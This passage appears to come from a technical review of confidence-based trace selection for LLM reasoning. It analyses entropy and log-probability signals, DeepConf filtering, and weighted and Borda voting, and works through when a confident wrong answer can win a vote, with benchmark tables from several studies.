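Althoubi doesn't report the AUROC of answer log-probability alone, which would be the direct check. He does report the AUROC of answer-token entropy, which is closely related because a model that gives its answer token a probability near 1 also has low entropy there. With low entropy counted as high confidence, all four Qwen3 set-ups, including Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, scored above chance on MATH-500 (0.586 to 0.618). The Gemma-3 and Olmo-3 models all scored below chance (0.389 to 0.478), although the Gemma-3 models have positive weights on log-probability.

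The weights therefore suggest the opposite of the single-signal results for both Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and the Gemma-3 models. A true reversal is still possible because entropy and log-probability aren't identical, but the conflict makes it doubtful that certainty alone predicts error in Qwen3-8B. It is safer to conclude only that log-probability had a negative weight once the selector had the other five signals.

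The estimate is also imprecise. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got 95.7% of its 4,000 MATH-500 responses right, which leaves about 170 errors. Only 25 problems had two or more wrong answers. Althoubi gives no confidence intervals for the weights. Still, all four reasoning set-ups have negative weights and three of the other four have positive ones, and noise in a single fit wouldn't explain that pattern.

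Even for one model, the direction in which answer-token entropy predicts correctness can depend on the problems. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, its AUROC was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME. A developer who reversed the score after seeing only the MATH-500 result would have lowered the AUROC on AIME from 0.803 to 0.197.

### Moving a score to another model family

Althoubi also fitted the six-signal selector on one family of models and applied it to another, using the four benchmarks he had left out of the fitting. Each cell below gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

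| Fitted on | Tested on Gemma-3 | Tested on Olmo-3 | Tested on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148, 0.819 | 0.343, 0.837 | 0.142, 0.728 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264, 0.813 | 0.097, 0.870 | 0.152, 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189, 0.806 | 0.097, 0.864 | 0.099, 0.843 |

The Gemma-3 selector had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for Olmo-3's own selector, but its AUROC was only 0.033 lower. It could still rank the Olmo-3 answers roughly correctly, but a score above 0.9 would no longer indicate the same chance of being correct as it had for Gemma-3. The square-root example shows the same effect, except that in these real data the ranking also got somewhat worse.

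Calibration sometimes transfers between models, as with the Qwen3 selector, which was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own selector. Ranking can also get worse on a new model. The Gemma-3 selector's AUROC on Qwen3 was 0.728, compared with 0.843 for Qwen3's own selector, though its calibration error was only moderately higher.

Agreement had the largest weight in every selector, so these results mostly concern how well agreement transfers. A score built only from token probabilities could transfer less well, because answer-token entropy varied so much between models and benchmarks.

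### What the end of a trace contains

DeepConf's tail confidence normally includes the final answer, but a single token hardly changes an average over 2,048 tokens. Bahuguna measured this dilution using entropy, in 2,560 samples from 40 questions. The answer token had an average entropy of 0.054, but including it lowered the average over the whole trace only from 0.2237 to 0.2232.

Text written after the answer settles makes up a much larger share of the tail window. Suppose token confidence is 14 while the model is working out the answer and 18 while it is checking, restating and writing up. If the answer settles 1,500 tokens before the end, the trace has a tail confidence of 16.9. If it settles 300 tokens before the end, the tail confidence is 14.6. The first trace scores higher whether or not its answer is right, because tail confidence in this example depends only on how much the model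 wrote after the answer settled.

That might still be useful, because a model that reaches an answer early and confirms it may be more likely to be right than one that doesn't reach an answer until the last few hundred tokens. But when a problem has a quick wrong solution, the early answer would often be wrong, as with Henry's 40 miles.

The evidence on late tokens is mixed. Bahuguna cites Thoria and colleagues (2026), who looked for a point in the trace after which token-level uncertainty no longer helps to detect failures. They found one in 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. Where such a point exists, tail tokens after it should add little. But for four of the five models that Iwase and colleagues tested, tail confidence ranked traces of the same problem by correctness better than chance.

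Tail confidence did worse than chance on the fifth model, Ministral3-14B. Equally confident endings in correct and incorrect traces would only bring it down to chance, so the incorrect traces must have ended more confidently, perhaps because they settled on an answer earlier or repeated themselves more.

Researchers could test these explanations by cutting traces at many points, as Hwang and colleagues did, and finding where each trace's answer stops changing. They could then compute confidence separately for the tokens before and after that point and compare the two within-problem AUROCs. If the useful information comes before the answer settles, confidence from a window ending at that point should be better for selecting traces than confidence from a window ending at the last token.

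## When confident wrong traces win the vote

Ministral3-14B's incorrect traces tended to score higher than its correct ones, but filtering by confidence may not change the answer to a given problem. For a wrong answer to win a filtered vote, several wrong traces must agree on it. If the right answer was ahead before filtering, those wrong traces must also pass the filter at a higher rate than the right ones. The larger the right answer's lead, the larger this gap must be.

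### The survival condition

For one problem, let $p$ be the share of traces that give the right answer and $q$ the share that give the most common wrong answer. A filter keeps a fraction $r$ of the right traces and a fraction $s$ of the traces with that wrong answer. If each remaining trace has one vote, the right answer beats the wrong one when

$$pr > qs$$

When $p > q$, a plain vote returns the right answer, and filtering makes the vote wrong if $s/r > p/q$. When $q > p$, the plain vote is wrong, and filtering corrects it if $r/s > q/p$.

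Suppose 55 of 100 traces are right, 35 share one wrong answer, and the other 10 each give a different wrong answer. The ratio $p/q$ is 1.57. Ten traces picked at random would include, on average, five or six right ones and three or four with the shared wrong answer. If the ten most confident traces include 4 right ones and 6 with the shared wrong answer, the survival rates are 4/55 (7.3%) and 6/35 (17.1%). The wrong answer's survival rate is 2.36 times the right answer's, which exceeds 1.57, so the vote flips to the wrong answer. If the counts are reversed, with 35 right traces, 55 sharing the wrong answer, and a top ten of 6 right and 4 wrong, the vote flips from the wrong answer to the right one.

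The condition has to hold against every wrong answer, but wrong answers are easy to beat when they differ from one another. If the 45 wrong traces all gave different answers, a top ten with 4 right and 6 wrong would still return the right answer, which would have four votes while each wrong answer had one. Best-of-N selection lacks this protection because a single wrong trace at the top decides the result.

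A filter that discards few traces can do only limited damage. Discarding 10 of the 100 traces removes at most 10 votes for the right answer, which would still lead by 45 to 35. In general, a filter that discards a share $d$ of the traces can't change the winner of an unweighted vote if the winner leads by more than $d$. This is one reason keeping the top 90% is safer than keeping the top 10%.

The condition also applies to early stopping, since a stopped trace loses its vote.

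### Why weighting rarely changes the winner

Confidence-weighted voting keeps every trace, so only the weights can change the result. Suppose the 55 right traces have an average confidence of 10 and the 35 wrong ones have an average of 11. The right answer still wins, with a weighted total of $55 \times 10 = 550$ against $35 \times 11 = 385$. The wrong traces are 10% more confident, but they would need to be at least 57% more confident to win.

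Token-confidence scores for the same problem often differ by much less than that. The two traces about the price of 16 glasses, for example, had self-certainty scores only 4% apart. Differences of this size change the result only when the vote is nearly tied. If 52 right traces score 10 each and 48 wrong ones score 11 each, the totals are 520 and 528, and the wrong answer wins.

Althoubi found that weighted and plain voting returned the same answer in 98.5% of the combinations of problem and weighting method he tested. He used only eight traces per problem, so even a one-vote lead could be hard to overturn. For example, three traces can outweigh four only if their average weight is more than a third higher. Many problems also had nearly unanimous votes, so moderate weights could not change the answer.

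Filtering acts like a much more extreme form of weighting. If the cut-off falls between two traces' scores, the higher-scoring trace keeps its whole vote and the other loses its vote entirely, even if the scores differ by only 0.01.

### Higher on average but outnumbered at the top

Henry's three highest-scoring traces were all wrong, even though the AUROC was above 0.5. The same can happen with hundreds of traces if the scores of the wrong ones are more spread out. Suppose the scores of right traces follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the wrong traces have a slightly lower mean, −0.2, but a standard deviation of 1.5. The AUROC is

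$$\Phi\left(\frac{0 - (-0.2)}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1.5^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.11) = 0.54$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table shows what remains of 550 right traces and 350 that share a wrong answer as the cut-off rises.

| Cut-off | Right traces kept | Wrong traces kept | Expected votes, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 550 to 350 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 70.3% | 463 to 246 |
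| 0 | 50.0% | 44.7% | 275 to 156 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 87 to 74 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.1% | 13 to 25 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1 to 6 |

A mild filter helps here because it removes the lowest-scoring traces, which are mostly wrong. But the highest-scoring traces are also mostly wrong. With a cut-off of 2, a wrong trace is three times as likely to be kept as a right one, which is more than enough for the wrong answer to overtake the right one in the vote.

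Giving both groups a standard deviation of 1 changes the result, although the AUROC is almost the same (0.56). At a cut-off of 2, the filter keeps 2.3% of right traces and 1.4% of wrong ones, and stricter cut-offs favour the right answer even more. With 35 right traces and 55 wrong ones, the right answer could win the vote after filtering. Two scores with nearly equal AUROCs can have opposite effects under the same strict filter. A researcher needs the survival rates of right and wrong traces at the filter's cut-off to tell the two scores apart.

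The wider spread is an assumption here, but it could easily occur in practice. One trace might apply a familiar but unsuitable method and quickly reach a wrong answer in predictable text, while another reaches the same answer after a long, confused attempt. The first trace would get a high confidence score and the second a low one.

### Stricter filters and more traces

Tightening a filter moves the cut-off into a part of the score distribution where $r/s$ may be better or worse, and it leaves fewer votes.

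The second effect lowers accuracy even if the score contains no information. Suppose each trace has a 55% chance of being right, a 35% chance of giving the shared wrong answer and a 10% chance of giving some other answer. If the filter keeps 51 traces at random, the shared wrong answer beats the right one about 6% of the time, counting a tie as half. If it keeps 13, this happens about 22% of the time. A strict filter helps only if it improves the mix of traces enough to make up for this extra noise.

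*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* found that DeepConf scores changed the results of majority voting only marginally, except under a strict filter that kept 10% of traces. The paper sampled 128 traces per question, so this filter left about 13 votes, compared with about 51 in the original DeepConf experiments. The paper attributes the filter's weaker performance to the smaller number of traces and doesn't treat it as evidence against filtering in general.

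Sampling more traces reduces the noise, but it doesn't change $r$ and $s$ when the filter keeps a fixed percentage. The vote then becomes more reliably right if $pr > qs$ and more reliably wrong if $pr < qs$. In the unequal-spread example, suppose another 10% of the traces give scattered wrong answers and have the same score distribution as the other wrong traces. About 40% of the traces in the top 10% would then be right, and about 47% would give the shared wrong answer. The shared wrong answer would beat the right one about 60% of the time with 100 traces, 71% with 512 and 94% with 4,096.

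A rule that keeps a fixed number of traces becomes stricter as $N$ grows. Keeping ten traces means keeping the top 10% of 100 but only the top 1% of 1,000. Best-of-N selection is the extreme case, because it always keeps one trace. Sampling more traces makes its choice more accurate if most of the highest-scoring traces are right, and less accurate if most of them are wrong.

Fu and colleagues warn that keeping very few traces risks a wrong answer if the model is biased. In their tests, keeping the most confident 10% of traces instead of the top 90% raised accuracy from 69.9% to 79.0% for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT25 but lowered it from 82.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Each test has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to between one and two problems. We can't tell from the accuracies which problems had different results, or what $r$ and $s$ were on them.

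### How often wrong traces agree

Whether wrong traces can win a vote depends on how many of them give the same answer. Althoubi measures this with the collision index, the chance that two wrong traces drawn at random from the same problem have the same final answer. If a problem has $n$ wrong traces, and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

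The index is 0 if every wrong answer is different and 1 if they are all the same. Henry's seven wrong traces gave 40 four times, 45 twice and 35 once, so the index is $(12 + 2 + 0)/42 = 0.33$.

In Althoubi's ten comparisons of Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, turning reasoning on raised the average index by 0.035 to 0.431, with a median increase of 0.133.

The index needs at least two wrong traces per problem, and the models make fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the raw comparison uses different sets of problems for the two modes. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had 117 problems with enough wrong traces with reasoning off and only 25 with it on. Those 25 might be problems where one mistake is especially likely. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes produced at least two wrong traces. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that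 had enough problems, with a median increase of 0.124.

The individual estimates are imprecise. In the matched comparison, the 95% intervals exclude zero in only three of the nine cases, all on multiple-choice benchmarks. The main evidence is the consistent direction of the change. This consistency is less conclusive than it would be across nine or ten independent results, because all the results come from two models in one family.

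Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers, for example from 522 to 339 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence that errors became more concentrated, because a more accurate model would produce fewer distinct answers even if its remaining mistakes were just as scattered. The model gave only about 170 wrong responses with reasoning on, so most of the 339 answers must have been correct answers to different problems. The collision index avoids this problem by comparing only wrong answers to the same problem.

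### Fewer problems that wrong answers can win

Reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer problems where a shared wrong answer could win a plain vote. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the usable traces were right (at most three of eight). Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of such problems fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on. The share fell in every comparison, by a factor of 1.39 to 6.52.

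The table gives both measures for Qwen3-8B. The collision index covers only the matched problems.

| Benchmark | Collision index, off | Collision index, on | Mostly wrong, off | Mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.13 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.14 | 0.27 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.64 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.74 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

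The drop in problems with mostly wrong answers was largest in competition mathematics, where answers are open-ended, and smallest on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Wrong answers also agreed most often on the multiple-choice benchmarks, partly because there are only a few options. GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice, therefore has both conditions for a confident wrong majority, even with reasoning on.

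A right answer can still win with a minority of the votes if the wrong votes are split among different answers. When one to three of the eight traces were right, the plain vote returned the right answer on 9.8% of problems for the four reasoning set-ups and 14.4% for the four others. This difference fits the reasoning set-ups' higher collision index, but Althoubi doesn't treat it as confirmed because those set-ups had too few such problems for a clear result.

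When most traces were right, plain voting returned a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of problems for every combination of model and benchmark. A strict filter can turn a correct majority into a wrong one, as in the 55-to-35 example. Althoubi tested weighted votes but not filters, so his results don't measure how often this happens.

### Errors that appear in every sample

Sometimes a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, so a vote has no correct answer to pick. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives with greedy decoding and repeats, with the same meaning, in all of 15 further samples. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on factual and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly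 more.

For these questions $p$ is 0 among the samples, so no selection method can return the right answer, and filtering can't make the result worse. Self-consistent errors therefore limit what any selection method can achieve, but they don't explain why a filter would do worse than a plain vote.

One question is whether wrong answers that a model repeats also get higher confidence scores. Tan and colleagues used a score computed from token probabilities to compare correct answers with each kind of error. The table shows the score's AUROC on SciQ, a set of science questions.

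| Model | Against inconsistent errors | Against self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

For all four models, the score was worse at distinguishing the repeated errors from correct answers. For short answers, this is largely because of how sampling works. If a model writes an answer with no reasoning before it, the probability of the answer's text is also how often the model will sample it at temperature 1, so an error that appears in all 15 samples must have a high probability. The link between probability and frequency is much weaker for long reasoning traces, because thousands of different texts can lead to the same answer and each is extremely unlikely. The AUROCs also compare answers to different questions, so they can't give $r$ and $s$ for a single problem.

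### Strong agreement on wrong answers

When most but not all traces share a wrong answer, selection can still help. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs submitted by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On GPQA-Diamond, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40% to 56%).

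If 80% of the traces share a wrong answer, at most 20% can be right. The right traces would then win the vote only if they were more than four times as likely as the wrong ones to survive the filter. If 90% share the wrong answer, the right traces would have to be more than nine times as likely to survive.

The 48% figure applies only to one model, which answered without a step-by-step prompt. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version. Ding later repeated the test on 48 questions with a recorded version, and GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more often than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini without being more accurate. Some of the agreement came from the position of the answer options, and that part would not carry over to open-ended problems.

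In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found consistent errors in stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked finance questions in several versions, for example paraphrased, translated or with the options reordered. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most errors were consistent largely because most answers were. Based on the paper's counts, 5.8% of high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others, so agreement was still informative. Zhang and colleagues changed the question instead of sampling many traces for the same prompt, but their closest test to repeated sampling kept the question the same and varied the reasoning instructions. In that test, about 70% of high-consistency errors were identical in every version.

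### Problems on which voting lowers accuracy

When a wrong answer is more common than the right one, a plain vote over many traces does worse than a single trace. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* calls this backfire and measures it by comparing a 64-trace vote with a single trace on each GPQA-Diamond problem. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the 198 problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were smaller than the gains. Voting can't lower accuracy on a problem by more than its single-trace accuracy. The largest loss was 47 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70 points.

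The backfire rates are high mostly because the benchmark is hard for these small models. Llama's single-trace accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With 64 traces, the vote on most problems is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If it is nearly always wrong and at least a few traces are right, the problem counts as backfire, even if single-trace accuracy was only 5%. The backfire rate should therefore be close to the share of problems that the vote gets wrong, which was 63.1% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama.

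Agreement didn't reliably identify the problems where voting failed. When at least 75% of the traces agreed, the shared answer was right on 52.5% of problems for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also used the mean token entropy of four traces to decide whether to return their most common answer or take the full vote. For both models, this rule's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of always taking the full vote.

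The same study allows a rough check of the survival condition. With all problems pooled, a filter that keeps traces with an answer-token margin above 10 nats would keep 82.0% of Qwen's correct samples and 76.2% of its incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.08. If 30% of the traces for a problem are right and 50% share a wrong answer, the ratio would have to exceed 1.67 for the right answer to win the vote. As noted earlier, even the small pooled advantage disappears when samples are compared within the same problem.

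These rates combine all the wrong answers to a problem, so traces with the most common wrong answer might pass the filter at a different rate. The cut-off is also mild and keeps more than three-quarters of the samples. A top-10% filter would use a much higher cut-off, and the published figures don't include pass rates at that level.

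## Comparisons of confidence selection with majority voting

A strict confidence filter corrects the majority vote on some problems and makes it wrong on others, but most published comparisons report only the net change in benchmark accuracy. The largest gains over majority voting come from DeepConf's filter. Milder methods, such as confidence-weighted voting, usually change accuracy by less than one percentage point.

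### DeepConf's results with 512 traces

Fu and colleagues generated a pool of 4,096 traces for each problem. They drew 512 traces from the pool, applied each selection rule, and averaged the accuracy over 64 such draws. Their main comparison covers three models on AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT25, BRUMO25 (problems from the Brown University Math Olympiad) and GPQA-Diamond. One of the models, DeepSeek-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

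The table gives accuracy in percent. The three filters on the right also weight the remaining votes by confidence.

| Model and benchmark | One trace | Plain vote | Weighted by mean confidence | Top 10%, bottom-10% confidence | Top 10%, tail confidence | Top 90%, tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 81.3 |
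| DeepSeek-8B, BRUMO25 | 80.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 62.8 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO25 | 78.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 93.3 |
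| Qwen3-32B, HMMT25 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 68.9 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 91.9 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BRUMO25 | 75.6 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

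Weighting the votes by mean confidence never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The gains came from discarding 90% of the traces.

Keeping the top 10% of traces by tail confidence beat plain majority voting in 11 of the 14 settings and lost in three. Four of the 11 gains were smaller than one point, and the largest was 14.3 points, for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT25. The largest loss was 4.0 points, for GPT-OSS-120B on the same benchmark. Keeping the top 10% by bottom-10% confidence produced seven gains, two ties and five losses.

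The two scores gave opposite results most consistently on GPQA-Diamond, the only benchmark outside mathematics. For both models in the table, tail filtering raised accuracy there and bottom-10% filtering lowered it. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, which they tested separately.

These accuracies come from the August 2025 preprint. Fu and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, and the abstract of that version gives the same main results of up to 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 and up to 84.7% fewer tokens.

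### Most of the gain comes from one model

The preprint's appendix adds Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, for a total of 23 settings. Tail filtering at 10% raised accuracy in 16 of them, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in six. The average gain was 1.5 points, but gains differed greatly between models.

| Model | Settings | Average change from plain voting | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
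| DeepSeek-8B | 5 | +5.5 | +14.3 (HMMT25) | +0.1 (BRUMO25) |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | +1.2 | +6.6 (AIME 2024) | −6.9 (AIME 2025) |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | +0.4 | +4.1 (AIME 2024) | −2.1 (BRUMO25) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | +0.6 | +2.9 (AIME 2025) | −4.0 (HMMT25) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | −1.0 | +0.6 (AIME 2025) | −2.7 (BRUMO25) |

DeepSeek-8B accounts for about 80% of the total gain. Over the other 18 settings, tail filtering gained an average of only 0.4 points.

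On the same 30 problems from AIME 2025, tail filtering raised DeepSeek-8B's score by 5.1 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 6.9, although the two models have the same size and architecture. Their different post-training could explain this, as could the token limit, which was about 64,000 per trace for DeepSeek-8B and 32,000 for Qwen3-8B.

The choice of confidence score mattered less on average than the choice of model. Plain voting averaged 83.0% over the 23 settings. Keeping only the top 10% of traces gave 83.9% when they were ranked by mean confidence, 84.0% by bottom-10% confidence, 84.4% by lowest group confidence, and 84.5% by tail confidence. Nearly three-quarters of the gap between the mean and tail filters comes from GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT25, where the mean filter scored 80.3%. The evidence that local scores filter better than mean confidence therefore depends heavily on one model's answers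 to 30 problems.

### Thirty problems and 64 draws

On a 30-problem benchmark, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so GPT-OSS-120B's rise from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 is a gain of less than one problem. DeepSeek-8B's 14.3-point gain on HMMT25 is about four problems.

The accuracies don't always match a whole number of problems because they average over 64 draws. If the filtered vote is right in half of the draws for a problem, that problem counts as half right. More draws would show more precisely how the filter performs on these 30 problems with this pool of traces, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how it would perform on other problems, because every draw uses the same 30.

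If the filter changed the result on exactly four problems, and each change was equally likely to help or harm, all four would be improvements one time in 16. Even the largest gain in the table is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Results from several models provide less evidence than they seem to, because the models answered the same problems. On AIME 2024, for example, tail filtering gained 6.6 points for both DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-8B. That gain is two problems for each model, and both models could have gained the same two.

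One baseline also has two different scores in the preprint. Plain voting over 512 traces from GPT-OSS-120B scored 86.7% on BRUMO25 in the comparison above but 83.8% in the early-stopping experiments. This 2.9-point difference is too large to come from the random draws and exceeds the filter's 2.7-point gain in that setting.

### Losses and the milder filter

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to "confidently wrong" cases, which they describe as rare. Keeping the top 10% of traces by lowest group confidence reduced accuracy in eight of 20 mathematics settings, so losses were common across settings. But the largest loss was 4.7 points, or between one and two problems, which fits their description of these cases as rare.

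The largest loss in the preprint came from filtering by mean confidence, which lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT25 from 92.9% to 80.3%, a net loss of nearly four problems. In the same setting, tail filtering lost about one problem, and filtering by lowest group confidence lost less than a third of one. If the explanation is right, the wrong traces had high average confidence but lower confidence in some stretches or at the end.

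Fu and colleagues recommend keeping the top 90% of traces when avoiding losses matters more than average accuracy. Using lowest group confidence to rank traces, this changed accuracy by −0.2 to +0.7 points in the same 20 settings, averaging +0.2.

Intermediate filters sometimes did best. For Qwen3-32B on HMMT25, keeping the top 25% of traces gave 67.3% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the top 10% and 63.4% for plain voting. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, accuracy fell steadily as the share of traces kept dropped below 90%. Keeping the top 10% worked best in six of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. A user would need problems with known answers to choose the percentage, and a percentage chosen on one benchmark might not suit another.

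### Token savings

When DeepConf stops traces early, its main advantage over a 512-trace vote is lower token use. DeepConf-low, the version that aims to keep the top 10% of traces, used 44% to 85% fewer tokens across the 23 settings. It was more accurate than plain voting in 15 settings, equally accurate in one and less accurate in seven.

The largest token reduction was for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, where DeepConf-low cut the total from 323 million to 49 million and raised accuracy from 97.1% to 97.9%. For Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, it cut the total from 277 million to 131 million but lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 78.1%. DeepConf-high, which is designed to keep the top 90% of traces, used 17% to 59% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +1.6 points.

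These savings are relative to a plain vote that always uses all 512 traces, and a smaller plain vote may be nearly as accurate. Fu and colleagues therefore also compared token use at equal accuracy, and found that DeepConf-low saved an average of 63% of tokens for DeepSeek-8B. However, in eight of the 20 mathematics settings, DeepConf-low did not match majority voting's accuracy with fewer tokens at any of the limits they tried, from 32 to 512 traces.

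Iwase and colleagues tested adaptive consistency, a rule that stops sampling early based only on plain vote counts. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems, it almost matched the full accuracy of plain voting with only 29% of the tokens.

DeepConf's rule for ending sampling counts confidence-weighted votes, but weighting barely changed accuracy in its offline tests. Unweighted votes might therefore give much of the same reduction in sampling. In simulations on a smaller model, Mallappa likewise found no advantage in stopping weak traces over sampling fewer traces.

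### Weighted votes over eight traces

Althoubi compared plain voting with seven kinds of weighted voting, using eight traces per problem. Six of the weightings each used one signal from the six-signal selector described earlier, and the seventh used the selector itself. Althoubi tested each weighting on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations.

With 280 tests, about 14 would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if weighting had no effect. Only five had p-values below 0.05 before correction. Althoubi used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/280, or about 0.00018. The smallest was 0.0161, so no combination was significantly better than plain voting.

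The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of the 65,576 comparisons. The other 1,010 average fewer than four disagreements per combination, but a simple sign test would need at least 13, all in favour of weighting, to give a p-value below 0.00018. The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting an improvement in any single combination.

When the weighted and plain votes disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so the plain vote was right at most 43.7% of the time. Overall, weighting gave at least 127 more right answers than plain voting, a gain of about 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to matter for most users. The comparisons also overlap, because each problem appears under every model and weighting.

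Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since weighting by mean confidence left their average accuracy at 83.0%. Their gains from filtering don't conflict with it, because Althoubi notes that he tested weighting, not filtering, and the top 10% of eight traces is less than one trace. His single signals also didn't include self-certainty or any of the DeepConf scores.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that P(True) required 46% fewer traces. This reduction may also reflect a small gain in accuracy, because each trace added to a vote improves accuracy less than the one before.

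### Votes weighted by rank

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty alone does worse than majority voting on questions with a single right answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of math problems and on CRUXEval-O, where the model predicts the output of a Python program. Best-of-N selection by self-certainty was less accurate than voting on all four, at both sample counts they report for each. With 64 traces on MATH, it scored 56.7%, compared with 63.4% for voting and 49.1% for a single trace.

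They then tried combining self-certainty with voting. Adding up the self-certainty behind each answer gave 63.5% on MATH, almost the same as plain voting. Choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty gave only 32.9%. An average ignores how many traces reached an answer, so one confident trace can beat 40 less confident ones that agree. The same rule scored 46.9% with eight traces, and sampling more made it worse because a larger number of rare answers had a chance to win.

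Their preferred method is Borda voting, which gives $(N-r+1)^p$ votes to the trace ranked $r$ out of $N$. At $p = 1.2$ and $N = 64$, the top-ranked trace gets 147 votes and the trace ranked 33rd gets 64. The most confident 10% of traces get about 21% of the votes, compared with 10% in a plain vote and 100% under DeepConf's strict filter.

| Method, 64 traces (32 on LiveBench-Math) | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
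|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 26.25 | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Best-of-N by self-certainty | 22.01 | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
| Borda voting, $p=0.3$ | 26.47 | 91.07 | 63.60 | 50.42 |
| Borda voting, $p=1.2$ | 26.69 | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |
| Borda voting, $p=2$ | 26.41 | 90.90 | 60.02 | 51.23 |

At $p = 1.2$, Borda voting beat plain voting on three of the four benchmarks in the table, by at most 0.7 points. On MATH, raising $p$ to 2 made Borda voting 3.4 points worse than plain voting. The best $p$ rose from 0.5 with eight traces to 1.2 with 64. Kang and colleagues recommend choosing $p$ by grid search, which again requires problems with known answers. They compared values of $p$ on the test problems themselves, so the reported gain at the best value is probably slightly too high.

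A single run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, gave similar results on the Level 3 problems in MATH. With 64 traces, majority voting scored 87.6%, best-of-N by self-certainty scored 84.1%, and Borda voting at $p = 1.2$ scored 88.1%.

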